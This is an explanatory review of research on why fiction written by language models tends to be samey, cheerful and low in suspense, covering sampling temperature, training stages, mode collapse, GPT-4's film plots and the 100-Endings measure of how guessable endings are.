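# Sameness and Missing Suspense in Fiction Written by Language Models

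## How language models come to write stories, and what it means for stories to be alike

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a complete short story from a one-line request. The stories are usually fluent, but readers and researchers complain that too little happens in them, with conflicts that resolve early and endings that are easy to guess. They also complain that the stories are too similar to one another, sometimes down to the characters' names. Researchers have been measuring both problems since 2024, when one group compared film plots by OpenAI's GPT-4 with human ones. By 2026, they could follow a single model through its training and see at which points its fiction changed. To understand those experiments, a reader needs to know how a model produces a story and what its developers do to it before release.

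### One token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A thousand-word story takes roughly 1,300 draws.

Suppose the text reads "The door opened and in came a", and the model gives "man" 60 per cent, "woman" 30 per cent and "goat" 10 per cent. One run in ten draws "goat", and every later draw in that run then has to fit a story with a goat in it. An early chance draw can therefore make two stories from the same prompt quite different. But if the model puts 99 per cent on one token at most of the points where a plot could turn, a hundred runs will mostly take the same turns.

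The user can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025). A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 raises the man's probability to 78 per cent and lowers the goat's to 2 per cent, while a temperature of 2 lowers the man's to 47 per cent and raises the goat's to 19 per cent. At zero the program always takes the most likely token, so every run gives the same text. At very high temperatures all tokens become about equally likely and the text turns to gibberish. A second common setting, top-p, limits the draw to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 95 per cent.

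### From base model to assistant

The probabilities come from training, which runs in stages. Most companies publish little about their training. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, publishes nearly everything about its OLMo models, and much of the research on model fiction depends on that. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) introduced a generation with open weights, open training data and thousands of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) did the same for the next generation, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Anyone can download OLMo from before and after each stage and have each copy write a story.

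Training first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Olmo 3's base model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in its main training run, largely from the web. A base model given the opening of a ghost story continues it, but one given the request "write me a ghost story" may well add four more requests, since such lines often appear in lists on the web.

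Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate good answers to requests. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but from a much narrower range of text. After SFT, the model responds to a request for a story by writing one.

The next stage is preference tuning, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of competing answers, and developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which OLMo uses, skips the reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the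 rejected one.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can verify, such as a correct calculation, code that passes its tests, or a reply in the requested format. No program can check whether a story is good, so if RLVR changes a model's fiction, the change is probably a side effect of training on other tasks.

Post-training takes much less time than training the base model, but it determines most of what a user notices about the model's manner. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model and about 9 days post-training its reasoning version, including running the stages several times to find good settings.

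### The first reports of mode collapse

Mode collapse is a model's concentration on a few outputs where many would be acceptable. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, an older family of models best known for making images, some of which ended up producing the same handful of pictures repeatedly. In November 2022 *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, applied the term to text-davinci-002, a tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Asked whether bugs are real, that model gave nearly the same answer on every run at temperature 1, often with more than 99 per cent of the probability on a single token, while the original GPT-3's answers varied widely. Which training stage causes the collapse has been disputed since then. The post first attributed it to RLHF, but this was wrong. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002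 with a supervised method called FeedME, and only its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, then reported more collapse in the supervised model than in the RLHF one.

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) was the first research paper to look for the effect in stories. It compared three OpenAI models: one with instruction tuning only (a form of SFT), one with RLHF added, and gpt-3.5-turbo, which was further tuned for conversation and ran the free version of ChatGPT. The prompts asked each model to write as a particular kind of author, and varied the author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, as well as the audience and the type of story. Each model received every combination once, and together they wrote 4,374 stories of up to about 300 words. Software then grouped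 the stories by shared vocabulary. Most stories from the two older models fit no coherent group, while those from gpt-3.5-turbo fell into many groups, some as specific as "kofi, tree, village, man". Names such as Amara, Rachel and Mary also kept recurring in the gpt-3.5-turbo stories, whichever author the prompt specified.

Hamilton suspected that "overalignment" caused the repetition, but the study's design cannot establish this because the three models differ in more than the amount of tuning, OpenAI has never released their training data, and the comparison includes no base model. The evidence for the repetition itself rests on one grouping method and a reading of the stories by hand. That early finding has held up well, but explaining it required a model whose training stages outsiders could inspect separately.

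Raising the temperature, the obvious remedy, helps less than one would expect. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent, a temperature of 1.2 still leaves the likelier token at about 98 per cent. Much higher temperatures make the few interesting tokens at the bottom of the list more probable, but also the thousands of absurd ones. Conjecture found that text-davinci-002's output barely changed at a temperature of 1.4 and became word salad at 1.9.

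Later tests on stories had similar results. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) found that higher temperature was only weakly linked to novelty and came with a loss of coherence. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tried twenty combinations of temperature and top-p on OLMo. Top-p had no consistent effect, and temperature appreciably changed only the SFT checkpoint, whose score for similarity among its own stories fell from 99.2 to 76.9 as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compared a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, that was trained for variety with one that was not. The ordinary version's stories were far less varied at temperature 1.2 than the other version's were at 0.8.

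*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that an OLMo model's output became as spread out as its training text at a temperature of about 1.9. But at that temperature, less of the output fell within the range of real continuations, and an independent language model scored the text as less plausible. Raising the temperature adds randomness everywhere, whereas a varied set of stories needs it at the points where a plot could plausibly go more than one way.

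### Flat stories and repeated stories

People who call machine fiction "samey" may mean either of two things, and it is easy to measure one but draw conclusions about the other.

Ten competent stories can all follow the same pattern. In one, two sisters fall out over a will; in another, a sailor comes home to a son who refuses to speak; in a third, a village blames its baker for a fire. Each story builds up a real quarrel, takes a turn or two, and ends in reconciliation. Someone who reads any one of them will probably be satisfied, but someone who reads all ten will know by the fourth how the fifth is going to end. Ten other stories could all differ from one another and all be dull. One might be twelve pages of unbroken dread, another a cheerful inventory of a kitchen, and a third an argument in which nobody ever changes position.

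The first ten show sameness across stories, meaning high similarity between different stories, whether from one model or several. The second ten show flatness within a story, meaning that theme, emotion or uncertainty varies little as the story unfolds. A model can have either fault without the other. Some research uses one name for both. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term in its title to the evenness of the steps by which one story moves from topic to topic, and also to the shrinking range of styles across a set of stories.

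Even a careful judge with good taste will miss the repeated reconciliations when marking stories one at a time, because the fault is in the set and the judge sees only one story from it. Each story gets the same mark whatever the other nine contain, so if only the average mark counts, the best possible set of ten is the highest-scoring story copied ten times. An ordinary user who asks for one bedtime story and likes it won't notice the repetition either, but a magazine editor or a teacher with two hundred stories to read will.

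Measuring variety alone has the opposite weakness, because ten pages of random letters would count as highly varied. Some similarity also comes from the prompt. Ten stories written from a prompt about sisters who make up should all end with the sisters making up. A raw similarity score therefore means little without knowing how similar human stories are under comparable conditions.

### Suspense, curiosity and surprise

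Stories can be flat in several ways, and a lack of suspense is the one with the longest-standing theory behind it. Much of that theory goes back to Meir Sternberg's 1978 book *Expositional Modes and Temporal Ordering in Fiction*. *Universals of Narrative and Their Cognitivist Fortunes (I)* (Sternberg, 2003) restates the argument that a narrative always involves two sequences, the order in which events happen and the order in which the text discloses them. The interplay between these sequences produces three effects. Suspense concerns the story's future, where the reader knows enough to expect something but does not know what. Curiosity concerns the story's past, where the reader can see that a piece is missing. Surprise also concerns the past, but the reader does not realize anything was missing until the text supplies it.

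The psychologists Brewer and Lichtenstein (1982), in *Stories Are to Entertain*, made this testable and illustrated the difference with one killing told in three ways. A sniper waits outside a house; Charles gets up, walks to the window and is shot. If the text mentions the sniper first, the reader feels suspense as Charles crosses the room, although Charles feels none. If the text leaves the sniper out and gives no hint of the omission, the breaking window surprises the reader. If the text opens with Charles dead and the police looking at broken glass, the reader is curious about what happened.

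Brewer and Lichtenstein wrote narratives that followed each pattern, stopped readers at fixed points and asked for ratings. Suspense rose after the threatening event and dropped at the outcome. Curiosity rose and fell in a similar way, and surprise rose sharply when the hidden fact was revealed. Readers preferred the narratives that produced these curves to those that produced none, and liked them even more when the feeling was resolved. A tidy ending is therefore not a fault in itself, and most readers want one. The complaint against model fiction has to be that the resolution comes too soon or was never in doubt.

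Low suspense is also not proof of bad writing. When the same two psychologists tested published stories, nearly all the ones from popular magazines produced the expected curves, but almost none of the avant-garde ones did. Fiction from literary magazines probably falls somewhere in between.

Another difficulty for the idea that suspense needs uncertainty is that some film fans say they find an action movie suspenseful every time they rewatch it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Suspense* gives this example against the idea, which it describes as close to dogma in philosophy and psychology. To compare stories, suspense here means a reader's uncertainty about an outcome the reader cares about, and narrative tension means the wider state of unresolved expectation that suspense, curiosity and surprise produce. A coin toss is uncertain, for example, but people don't find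 it suspenseful unless they have something at stake, such as money. Software can estimate a reader's uncertainty by trying to predict what comes next, but how much the reader cares is much harder to measure.

### The human stories used for comparison

Four collections of human fiction recur in the experiments. The largest source of amateur work is r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise and others reply with stories. It is useful for studying sameness because many people answer the same prompt. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) uses stories from it to check which words amateurs favour.

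The other three appear together in two studies from 2026. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) labels them professional, curated amateur and uncurated amateur, although Li and colleagues point out that the authors' identities are not checked in either amateur collection. The figures below are for the versions Li and colleagues used.

| Collection | Stories | Average length | How a story gets in |
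|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker*, 1945–2019 | 3,023 | 2,763 words | Professional editors select it |
| Tell Me a Story | 230 | 1,468 words | One of 28 recruited writers drafts it from a prompt and revises it in a workshop, whose leader approves it |
| StoryStar | 100 | 2,614 words | The author posts it on a free website, with no review |

These collections of human stories differ a good deal from one another. When Li and colleagues ran a classifier over the later parts of the stories, it marked about 41 per cent of sentences in *The New Yorker* as expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity, against about 26 per cent in Tell Me a Story and 23 per cent on StoryStar. A model's stories can therefore look very flat beside one collection and nearly normal beside another, so any claim that they are "less varied than human fiction" depends on which human fiction they are compared with. All three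 collections contain only short stories in English, and those in *The New Yorker* reflect the taste of one magazine's editors. Some of the StoryStar stories may have been written with a chatbot's help, since the site publishes whatever people send and Li and colleagues collected the stories in February 2026.

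## Film plots by GPT-4: happier arcs and early climaxes

Much of what people now say about fiction plots written by language models goes back to one comparison of film synopses. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected plot summaries from Wikipedia, had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each, and asked trained readers to mark how the plots developed. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so their numbers describe a model that is now more than three years old.

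### How the comparison worked

The researchers took 819 synopses of recent English-language films. They excluded films with long Wikipedia pages because GPT-4 might have memorised the plots of well-known films. To make recall harder, they also reworded each title and the first one to three sentences of each synopsis and changed all the names. GPT-4 then received the new title, the new opening and the film's genre, and wrote a synopsis of about the same length as the original.

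Sixteen annotators with backgrounds in English or story analysis read 440 of the resulting plots, with three annotators reading each one. A typical plot was about 700 words and 38 sentences long. For each plot, the annotators chose the best fit from the seven story arcs used by Tian and colleagues. A story arc is the course of the main character's fortunes from beginning to end, and the novelist Kurt Vonnegut popularised drawing stories as such curves.

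| Story arc | What happens to the main character |
|---|---|
| Rags to Riches | A gradual rise from a low start |
| Riches to Rags | A gradual fall from a high start |
| Man in a Hole | A good start, a crisis and a way out |
| Double Man in a Hole | Two falls, each with a recovery |
| Cinderella | A rise, a fall and a large final rise |
| Icarus | A rise and then a sharp fall |
| Oedipus | A fall, a rise and a large final fall |

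The annotators also marked the sentences where each of five turning points occurred. The guidelines illustrated these with *Jaws*. The opportunity, which starts the plot, comes when something pulls a swimmer underwater. The change of plans is the death of a boy, which forces the police chief to take the shark seriously. The point of no return comes when three men sail out to hunt the shark, the major setback when their boat's engine fails, and the climax when the chief kills the shark.

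One reader may see a crisis where another sees a minor obstacle. The annotators' agreement on arcs was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they agreed more closely on where the turning points fell.

To measure emotion, the researchers had GPT-4 identify the main character of each plot and supply three adjectives for how that character felt in each sentence, such as "anxious" or "relaxed". A published word list gives each adjective a score between 0 and 1 for valence (how positive the emotion is) and another for arousal (how intense it is). The researchers averaged these scores sentence by sentence to produce a valence curve and an arousal curve for the human plots and another pair for GPT-4's.

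### Fewer falls and longer aftermaths

Man in a Hole was the most common arc among the human plots, and GPT-4 used it in more than half of its plots. GPT-4 rarely used the gloomier arcs. Riches to Rags made up 14.6 per cent of the human plots and 1.3 per cent of GPT-4's, while Oedipus made up 9.3 per cent and 1.7 per cent. Together, these two falling arcs made up almost a quarter of the human plots and 3 per cent of GPT-4's, which is only six or seven plots if GPT-4 wrote about half of the 440. Rags to Riches was more common in GPT-4's plots, at 13.0 per cent compared with 4.4 per cent of the human plots.

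Within the plots, the first three turning points fell in about the same places in the human and GPT-4 synopses, but GPT-4's major setback and climax came earlier. One of the published examples is *The Dark and the Wicked*, a horror film about a brother and sister who return to the family farm, where their father is dying and a demon is at work. In the human synopsis, the setback is sentence 25 of 32 and the climax is sentence 28. In the remaining four sentences, the brother cuts his own throat and the demon takes the sister. In GPT-4's version, the siblings discover a family curse and make amends for it. The setback is sentence 17 of 31, and the climax is sentence 22, when their father starts to breathe more easily. In the remaining nine sentences, the neighbours hail the siblings as brave warriors and help restore the ranch, and the film ends on a sunset.

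The other published pair is similar. *Fair Play* is a thriller about a couple at a hedge fund whose relationship turns violent after the woman gets the promotion the man wanted. Its climax comes at sentence 30 of 32. In GPT-4's version, the climax comes at sentence 20 of 29, when the couple expose a corrupt boss. They later move to the country, and the last sentence is "The narrative ends leaving a lasting sense of suspense."

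Tian and colleagues call this poor pacing, and think GPT-4 gives too little space to the setback and the climax. In the two examples, though, much of it seems to come from the long endings. A turning point's position is measured as a share of the total length, so every sentence added after the climax makes the climax look earlier. GPT-4 wrote nine such sentences in each plot, while the human synopses had four in the horror plot and two in the thriller. Trimming GPT-4's endings to the human length moves its climaxes from about 70 per cent of the way through to 85 per cent in the horror plot and 91 per cent in the thriller, close to the human 88 and 94. The setback in the thriller then also falls where the human one does, but the one in the horror plot is still early. Two pairs are too few to settle the matter for the whole set, but they fit the complaint that model stories resolve too soon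 and then keep going.

The emotion curves fit this pattern as well. The main characters in the human plots had more intense and more negative emotions throughout than those in GPT-4's plots, and both gaps widened from the midpoint onwards. A character who is at peace for the last third of a plot will score high on valence (how positive the emotions are) and low on arousal (how intense they are).

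### What the synopses can and cannot show

Tian and colleagues use arousal to measure suspense, but their curves track the main character's emotions, and suspense is something the reader feels. In Brewer and Lichtenstein's sniper story, the reader is tense because Charles is calm and walks to the window. A curve of Charles's emotions would show low arousal in the most suspenseful version of that story. The curves are therefore better evidence of flat emotion than of missing suspense.

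GPT-4 also supplied the adjectives for its own plots, and it may describe its characters as more cheerful than a person would. This is probably not a serious problem for valence, because the arcs that human annotators chose show the same pattern, but the arousal curve has no comparable check.

A larger problem is that the two kinds of synopsis were produced differently. Screenwriters invented the human plots, studios or investors chose to film them, and Wikipedia volunteers then decided how much space to give each event. GPT-4 invented and summarised each plot in one step. Some of the difference in pacing may therefore come from summarising a finished film rather than making one up. The filter on fame could also matter, because little-known films may end unhappily more often than hits do, although matching the genres removes part of that problem. Since the researchers compared only synopses,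 they could not tell whether GPT-4 would have built up more tension in a full script.

One of the study's two explanations for GPT-4's habits is that models write plots badly because they understand plots badly. Tian and colleagues tested this by asking five models to find the turning points in the synopses. On average, people picked the agreed turning-point sentence 47 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus picked it about 31 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 25 per cent. When any answer within three sentences of the agreed one counted as correct, GPT-4 found the climax 71 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for people.

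GPT-4 was worse than people at reading plots, but this explains little about how it wrote them. A writer who cannot recognise a climax should put it too late about as often as too early. There is also no obvious reason why poor comprehension would make endings happy.

The other explanation is RLHF, which Tian and colleagues suggest may push a model's language towards a positive and helpful tone. This could well account for the happy endings, since the people who compare a chatbot's answers may prefer cheerful ones. But the researchers offer it only as "one possible explanation" and did not test it. They had no access to a pre-RLHF version of GPT-4 to compare, so the endings could instead come from supervised fine-tuning, the web text used to train the base model, or the request itself.

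### Asking for setbacks and for unhappy arcs

If GPT-4 underused setbacks and falling arcs, the simplest fix is to ask for them. The researchers had GPT-4 write an outline and then expand it into a story, in three versions. The first version placed no requirements on the outline. In the second, GPT-4 had to mark a point of no return, a major setback and a climax in the outline, with a definition of each. In the third, the researchers replaced GPT-4's setback and climax with ones written by people. Annotators then ranked the three stories without knowing which was which.

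| Share of first places | Plain outline | GPT-4's own turning points | Human turning points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspense | 7.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Provoking emotion | 14.6% | 39.3% | 48.3% |
| Overall preference | 13.5% | 43.8% | 44.9% |

Planning the turning points made a large difference, and annotators ranked the version without this planning last for suspense 82 per cent of the time. Human turning points did little better overall than GPT-4's own. The researchers say the human ones sometimes broke the logic of the plot that GPT-4 was building around them.

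In their abstract, Tian and colleagues report that the repairs improved diversity, suspense and arousal by "over 40%". For suspense, this is the difference between 7.9 and 48.3 per cent of first-place votes, or about 40 percentage points. It does not mean the stories became 40 per cent more suspenseful, because a ranking shows which story people found more suspenseful but not by how much. The gain in provoking emotion, the closest measure in the rankings to arousal, was smaller, at 25 points with GPT-4's own turning points and 34 with the human ones.

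The second repair was meant to make the stories less alike. The researchers told GPT-4 which of the seven arcs to follow, how many rises and falls to include, and how the main character's situation should begin and end. Annotators compared sets of these stories with sets that GPT-4 had written from plain outlines. They judged the arc-guided sets more diverse overall in 68 per cent of comparisons and less diverse in 23 per cent, with ties in the rest. The advantage was greatest for themes (64 per cent against 5) and types of conflict (55 against 5), and there was none for settings. The sample was probably tiny, since all the percentages fit a total of 22 comparisons. Part of the variety also came from the researchers, who supplied the arcs. A user who wants ten different stories can also supply arcs, but has to know which ones to ask for.

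GPT-4 produced the requested arc 54 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 71 per cent for Man in a Hole to 33 per cent for Cinderella and Riches to Rags. Tian and colleagues conclude that it struggles with negative plots, humble starts such as Cinderella's, and complicated courses such as Double Man in a Hole. Their figures for negative plots are mixed, since GPT-4 managed Icarus 67 per cent of the time and Oedipus 64 per cent, and both end in a fall. GPT-4 could evidently write unhappy endings on request, so their rarity in its unprompted stories looks more like a default than an inability.

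Two of the annotators explained their choices in interviews. One complained of GPT-4's plots that "the authors are unwilling to put characters in real risk", and that people settled their conflicts by "talking it out" or through some "community effort". An annotator also praised an arc-guided story in which a ghostly woman seems to be leading a man out of a burning manor but is leading him to his death. But GPT-4 could stay cheerful even when asked for disaster. In another arc-guided story, as an annotator remembered it, nearly everyone suffers a tragedy and the main character goes to jail, and GPT-4 still closed with the thought that "the deepest falls lead to the most poignant tales".

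### Whether the positive bias has lasted

The GPT-4 result is based on film synopses, but *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, cites it as a finding about stories by language models in general. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) repeats the phrase "homogeneously positive" from the same source. Whether the result holds that broadly depends on what other researchers found with other models.

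An experiment from the same period partly supports these findings. In September 2023, for *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues gave 100 German students one prompt each for an entertaining story of up to 400 words, and gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Using a standard dictionary program, they found that words for positive emotions made up 5.46 per cent of ChatGPT's text and 3.60 per cent of the students'. The share of words for negative emotions did not differ significantly (2.08 against 1.87 per cent). Judging by vocabulary, ChatGPT's stories were more cheerful than the students' but not free of trouble.

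Appel and colleagues then had 380 people read one story each. Readers felt slightly less drawn into ChatGPT's stories than into the human-written ones (4.65 versus 4.90 on a seven-point scale) but enjoyed them just as much. Personal pronouns, rather than the extra positivity, accounted for the difference, since ChatGPT used fewer of them and almost never wrote "I". Counts of happy words may therefore be a poor guide to whether a story works.

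Plots by a newer model were still gentle in 2024. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025), OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini wrote 50 stories for each of 236 countries, from prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". Whatever the country, the main character usually lived in or returned to a small town and solved a minor problem by reviving a tradition and organising a community event. In one story set in Ghana, the young people of a village are absorbed in their smartphones until the heroine puts on a festival and teaches everyone the old dances. The "community effort" that annoyed the annotator of GPT-4's film plots was now nearly the whole plot. However, the study had no human stories for comparison, and a prompt that mentions only a nationality may lead to stories about heritage.

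Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, included human stories and measured relationships between characters instead of endings. They used more than 1,200 science-fiction stories, about 250 from each of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and the rest by people. Software divided each story into short passages and linked any two characters who appeared in the same passage. A classifier then scored each link +1 or −1, depending on whether the pair's shared passages were positive or negative overall. The average score of a story's links measures how friendly its cast is, from −1 to 1.

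The human stories averaged −0.061, which means that slightly fewer than half of the links were positive. GPT-4o averaged 0.659, or about 83 per cent positive links. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 0.374, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.312 and GPT-4o mini 0.235. The human stories also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.398, compared with 0.25 or less for each model. All four models averaged more positive than negative links, and the two from OpenAI were the furthest apart.

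The measurement is crude because it uses the mood of a passage to judge the relationship between the people in it, so two friends running from a monster would count as enemies. The choice of human stories may matter even more. Nonaka and Perry took them from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books, so they compared 2024 models with science fiction that is generally decades old. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten characters or too few links between them, which reduced the human set from 255 to 168. Even so, the result points in the same direction as the one for film synopses, which came from different models, a different genre and a different method.

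The evidence for newer models is thinner. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) examines stories in which a person and a model took turns adding a sentence or two. The models' turns had an average valence of 0.004, compared with −0.089 for the people's. The gap is statistically significant but small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen model turn would be more positive than a randomly chosen human turn about 57% of the time.

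*Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate*, a follow-up by Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues (2026), identifies the models as GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, and adds pairs of people and pairs of models. The average difference in valence between partners was 0.060 when a person wrote with a model, 0.041 when two people wrote together and 0.028 when a model wrote with a copy of itself. Two people therefore differed in tone about two thirds as much as a person and a model did, though these figures don't show which partner was more positive. Co-writing probably also understates any bias, because each partner tends to follow the other's mood and neither controls the ending.

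The best evidence about endings in stories by recent models concerns how settled they are rather than how happy. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) compares characters in human stories with those from models of eight sizes in four families, and reports that the models' characters more often reach a definite conclusion. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison with models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that 47 per cent of the models' stories resolve through inner understanding or acceptance, against 27 per cent of the human ones. None of the thirty narrative features that best separate human stories from the models' concerns happy endings, and 88 per cent of the stories by Gemini 3 Flash have a bleak and oppressive setting.

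Other measurements also suggest that cheerfulness is no longer the best description of models' fiction. Li and colleagues report that post-training reduces its variation in emotion, theme and style. When Sui and colleagues tested how predictable endings were, the typical model story kept 22 per cent of its tension after a peak, against 54 per cent for stories in *The New Yorker*. A story can lose tension this way without becoming happy. If a widow accepts her husband's death in the last paragraph, for example, the arc may still fall, and an annotator looking for GPT-4's old bias toward happier arcs would count the story as an improvement.

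## Guessing the ending: a test of suspense

Tian and colleagues charted the characters' feelings in GPT-4's film plots, but a scene can be tense while everyone in it is calm. A more direct test of suspense is to stop partway through a story and try to guess how it ends. Sui and colleagues turned this into a measure called 100-Endings, in which one language model guesses the ending and another checks the guesses. Software can run the test at almost every sentence of hundreds of stories, which would be too much work for a panel of readers.

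### How 100-Endings works

The guesses come from Qwen3-32B, an open model made by Alibaba. It receives the story up to the end of a certain sentence, with an instruction to describe how the story ends. It does this 100 times, starting afresh each time, at a temperature of 1.2 so that the guesses vary. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then compares each guess with the real remainder of the story and answers yes or no. The share of noes is the no-rate at that position:

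no-rate = (guesses that do not match the real continuation) ÷ 100

John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village" is one of the *New Yorker* stories in the test. A married man, Richard, walks a guest, Rebecca, home through the snow, and she invites him up to her tiny apartment. After sentence 198, 91 per cent of the way through the story, 55 of the 100 guesses matched the real continuation and 45 did not, so the no-rate was 0.45. In one of the failed guesses, Richard pulls Rebecca to him. In Updike's story, they part at her door without starting an affair.

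The program repeats this at positions from 10 to 99 per cent of the way through the story, skipping those that follow very short sentences. The results form a curve, and the average of the curve is the story's mean no-rate. The late no-rate averages only the positions from 80 per cent onward, so it shows whether the ending is still open when the reader has almost reached it.

Two more statistics describe the curve's shape. Retention is how much of a peak remains over the next ten positions. If the no-rate climbs to 0.80 and then drops as low as 0.20, retention is 25 per cent, which suggests that the story raised a question and answered it almost at once. The inflection rate is the share of positions where the curve sharply reverses direction, forming an angle of 60 degrees or less once the program has smoothed it and scaled it to fit a square. Longer stories tend to have higher inflection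 rates because they have more positions, so Sui and colleagues treat this statistic as secondary.

### Suspense as an expected change of mind

Economists have a precise definition of suspense that also depends on guessing the outcome. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, imagine an audience that gives each possible outcome a probability and revises those probabilities as it learns more. A moment is suspenseful if the probabilities may be about to change a lot, and surprising if they have just changed a lot. In the basic version of the model:

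suspense = √ (expected value of the sum of (next probability − current probability)²)

surprise = √ (sum of (current probability − previous probability)²)

Both sums run over all the possible outcomes. Suppose a reader thinks a murder suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the next chapter will reveal which. Each probability will move by 0.5, so suspense is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. If the reader is already 95 per cent sure of the answer, suspense before the same chapter is only about 0.31. If the next chapter will reveal nothing about the suspect's guilt, suspense is zero, however unsure the reader is.

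*Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) tested this definition with a game based on blackjack and found that the definition explained players' feelings of suspense well. *Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation* (2020) ran a similar test on amateur stories from r/WritingPrompts. A measure based on how much uncertainty the next part of a story would remove matched readers' sentence-by-sentence suspense ratings better than a measure of surprise did.

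The no-rate is simpler: it measures how often guesses are wrong at the current point in the story, whereas Ely and colleagues' definition depends on how far the guesses are about to move. The two measures may differ for Ludmilla Petrushevskaya's "Poor Girl", which has a very high mean no-rate of 0.925 but a nearly flat curve. Its ending is hard to guess throughout, and few sentences make it any easier or harder. Joy Williams's "The Fellow" is a surreal story about a writers' residency where a guest disappears during a flood and a dog starts talking. Its mean is only 0.403, but its curve reverses sharply again and again.

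Ely and colleagues also worked out how an author should release information to create the most suspense. The audience's uncertainty should shrink as the story goes on, plot twists should become rarer and larger, and the answer should arrive only at the end. A no-rate that falls over the course of a story is therefore a fault only if it falls so early that nothing is left to find out.

### *The New Yorker* against ten models

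Sui and colleagues ran the test on 261 stories from *The New Yorker*, 100 from each of the two amateur collections, and 320 by ten language models. The ten models were the highest-ranked on EQ-Bench, a public leaderboard for creative writing, and each wrote one story for each of 32 prompts, without revision. The table also shows GPT-5.2 separately and includes the scores EQ-Bench's own judge gave each group.

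| Group | Mean no-rate | Late no-rate | Retention | Inflection rate | EQ-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 | 52% | 0.200 | 78.6 |
| Tell Me a Story (curated amateurs) | 0.693 | 0.311 | 39% | 0.128 | 60.9 |
| StoryStar (uncurated amateurs) | 0.656 | 0.375 | 35% | 0.166 | 45.8 |
| Ten leading models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 23% | 0.106 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 0.694 | 0.329 | 36% | 0.131 | 83.8 |

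Over a whole story, the difference is moderate, with about 37% of guesses right for the models' stories and 24% for *The New Yorker*'s. In the last fifth, when the typical model story has little left to reveal, the difference is large, at about 79% and 39%.

GPT-5.2 did better than the group overall. It was level with the curated amateurs on mean no-rate and slightly ahead on late no-rate, though still far behind *The New Yorker*. It is therefore too strong to conclude that models cannot hold tension, even for these models, all of which newer releases have since replaced.

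Length accounts for part of the gap. The average *New Yorker* story in the test has about 3,400 words and the average model story about 1,400. When 80 per cent has been told, nearly 700 words remain in the magazine's story and fewer than 300 in the model's, so more can still happen in the magazine's. Sui and colleagues sorted all the stories into four bands by word count. *The New Yorker* had the highest late no-rate in every band, and the models had the lowest in all but one, where StoryStar was slightly lower. But the magazine's lead over the models is smaller when stories of similar length are compared. Among stories of roughly 1,070 to 1,790 words, the late no-rate is 0.325 for the magazine and 0.222 for the models. If the magazine's stories had the same mix of lengths as the models', their late no-rate would be about 0.37 instead of 0.61, against 0.22 for the models. That estimate is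 rough, because only 32 of the magazine's stories fall in the two shorter bands, where most of the models' stories are. Length may also partly explain GPT-5.2's good result, since it wrote much longer stories than the other models.

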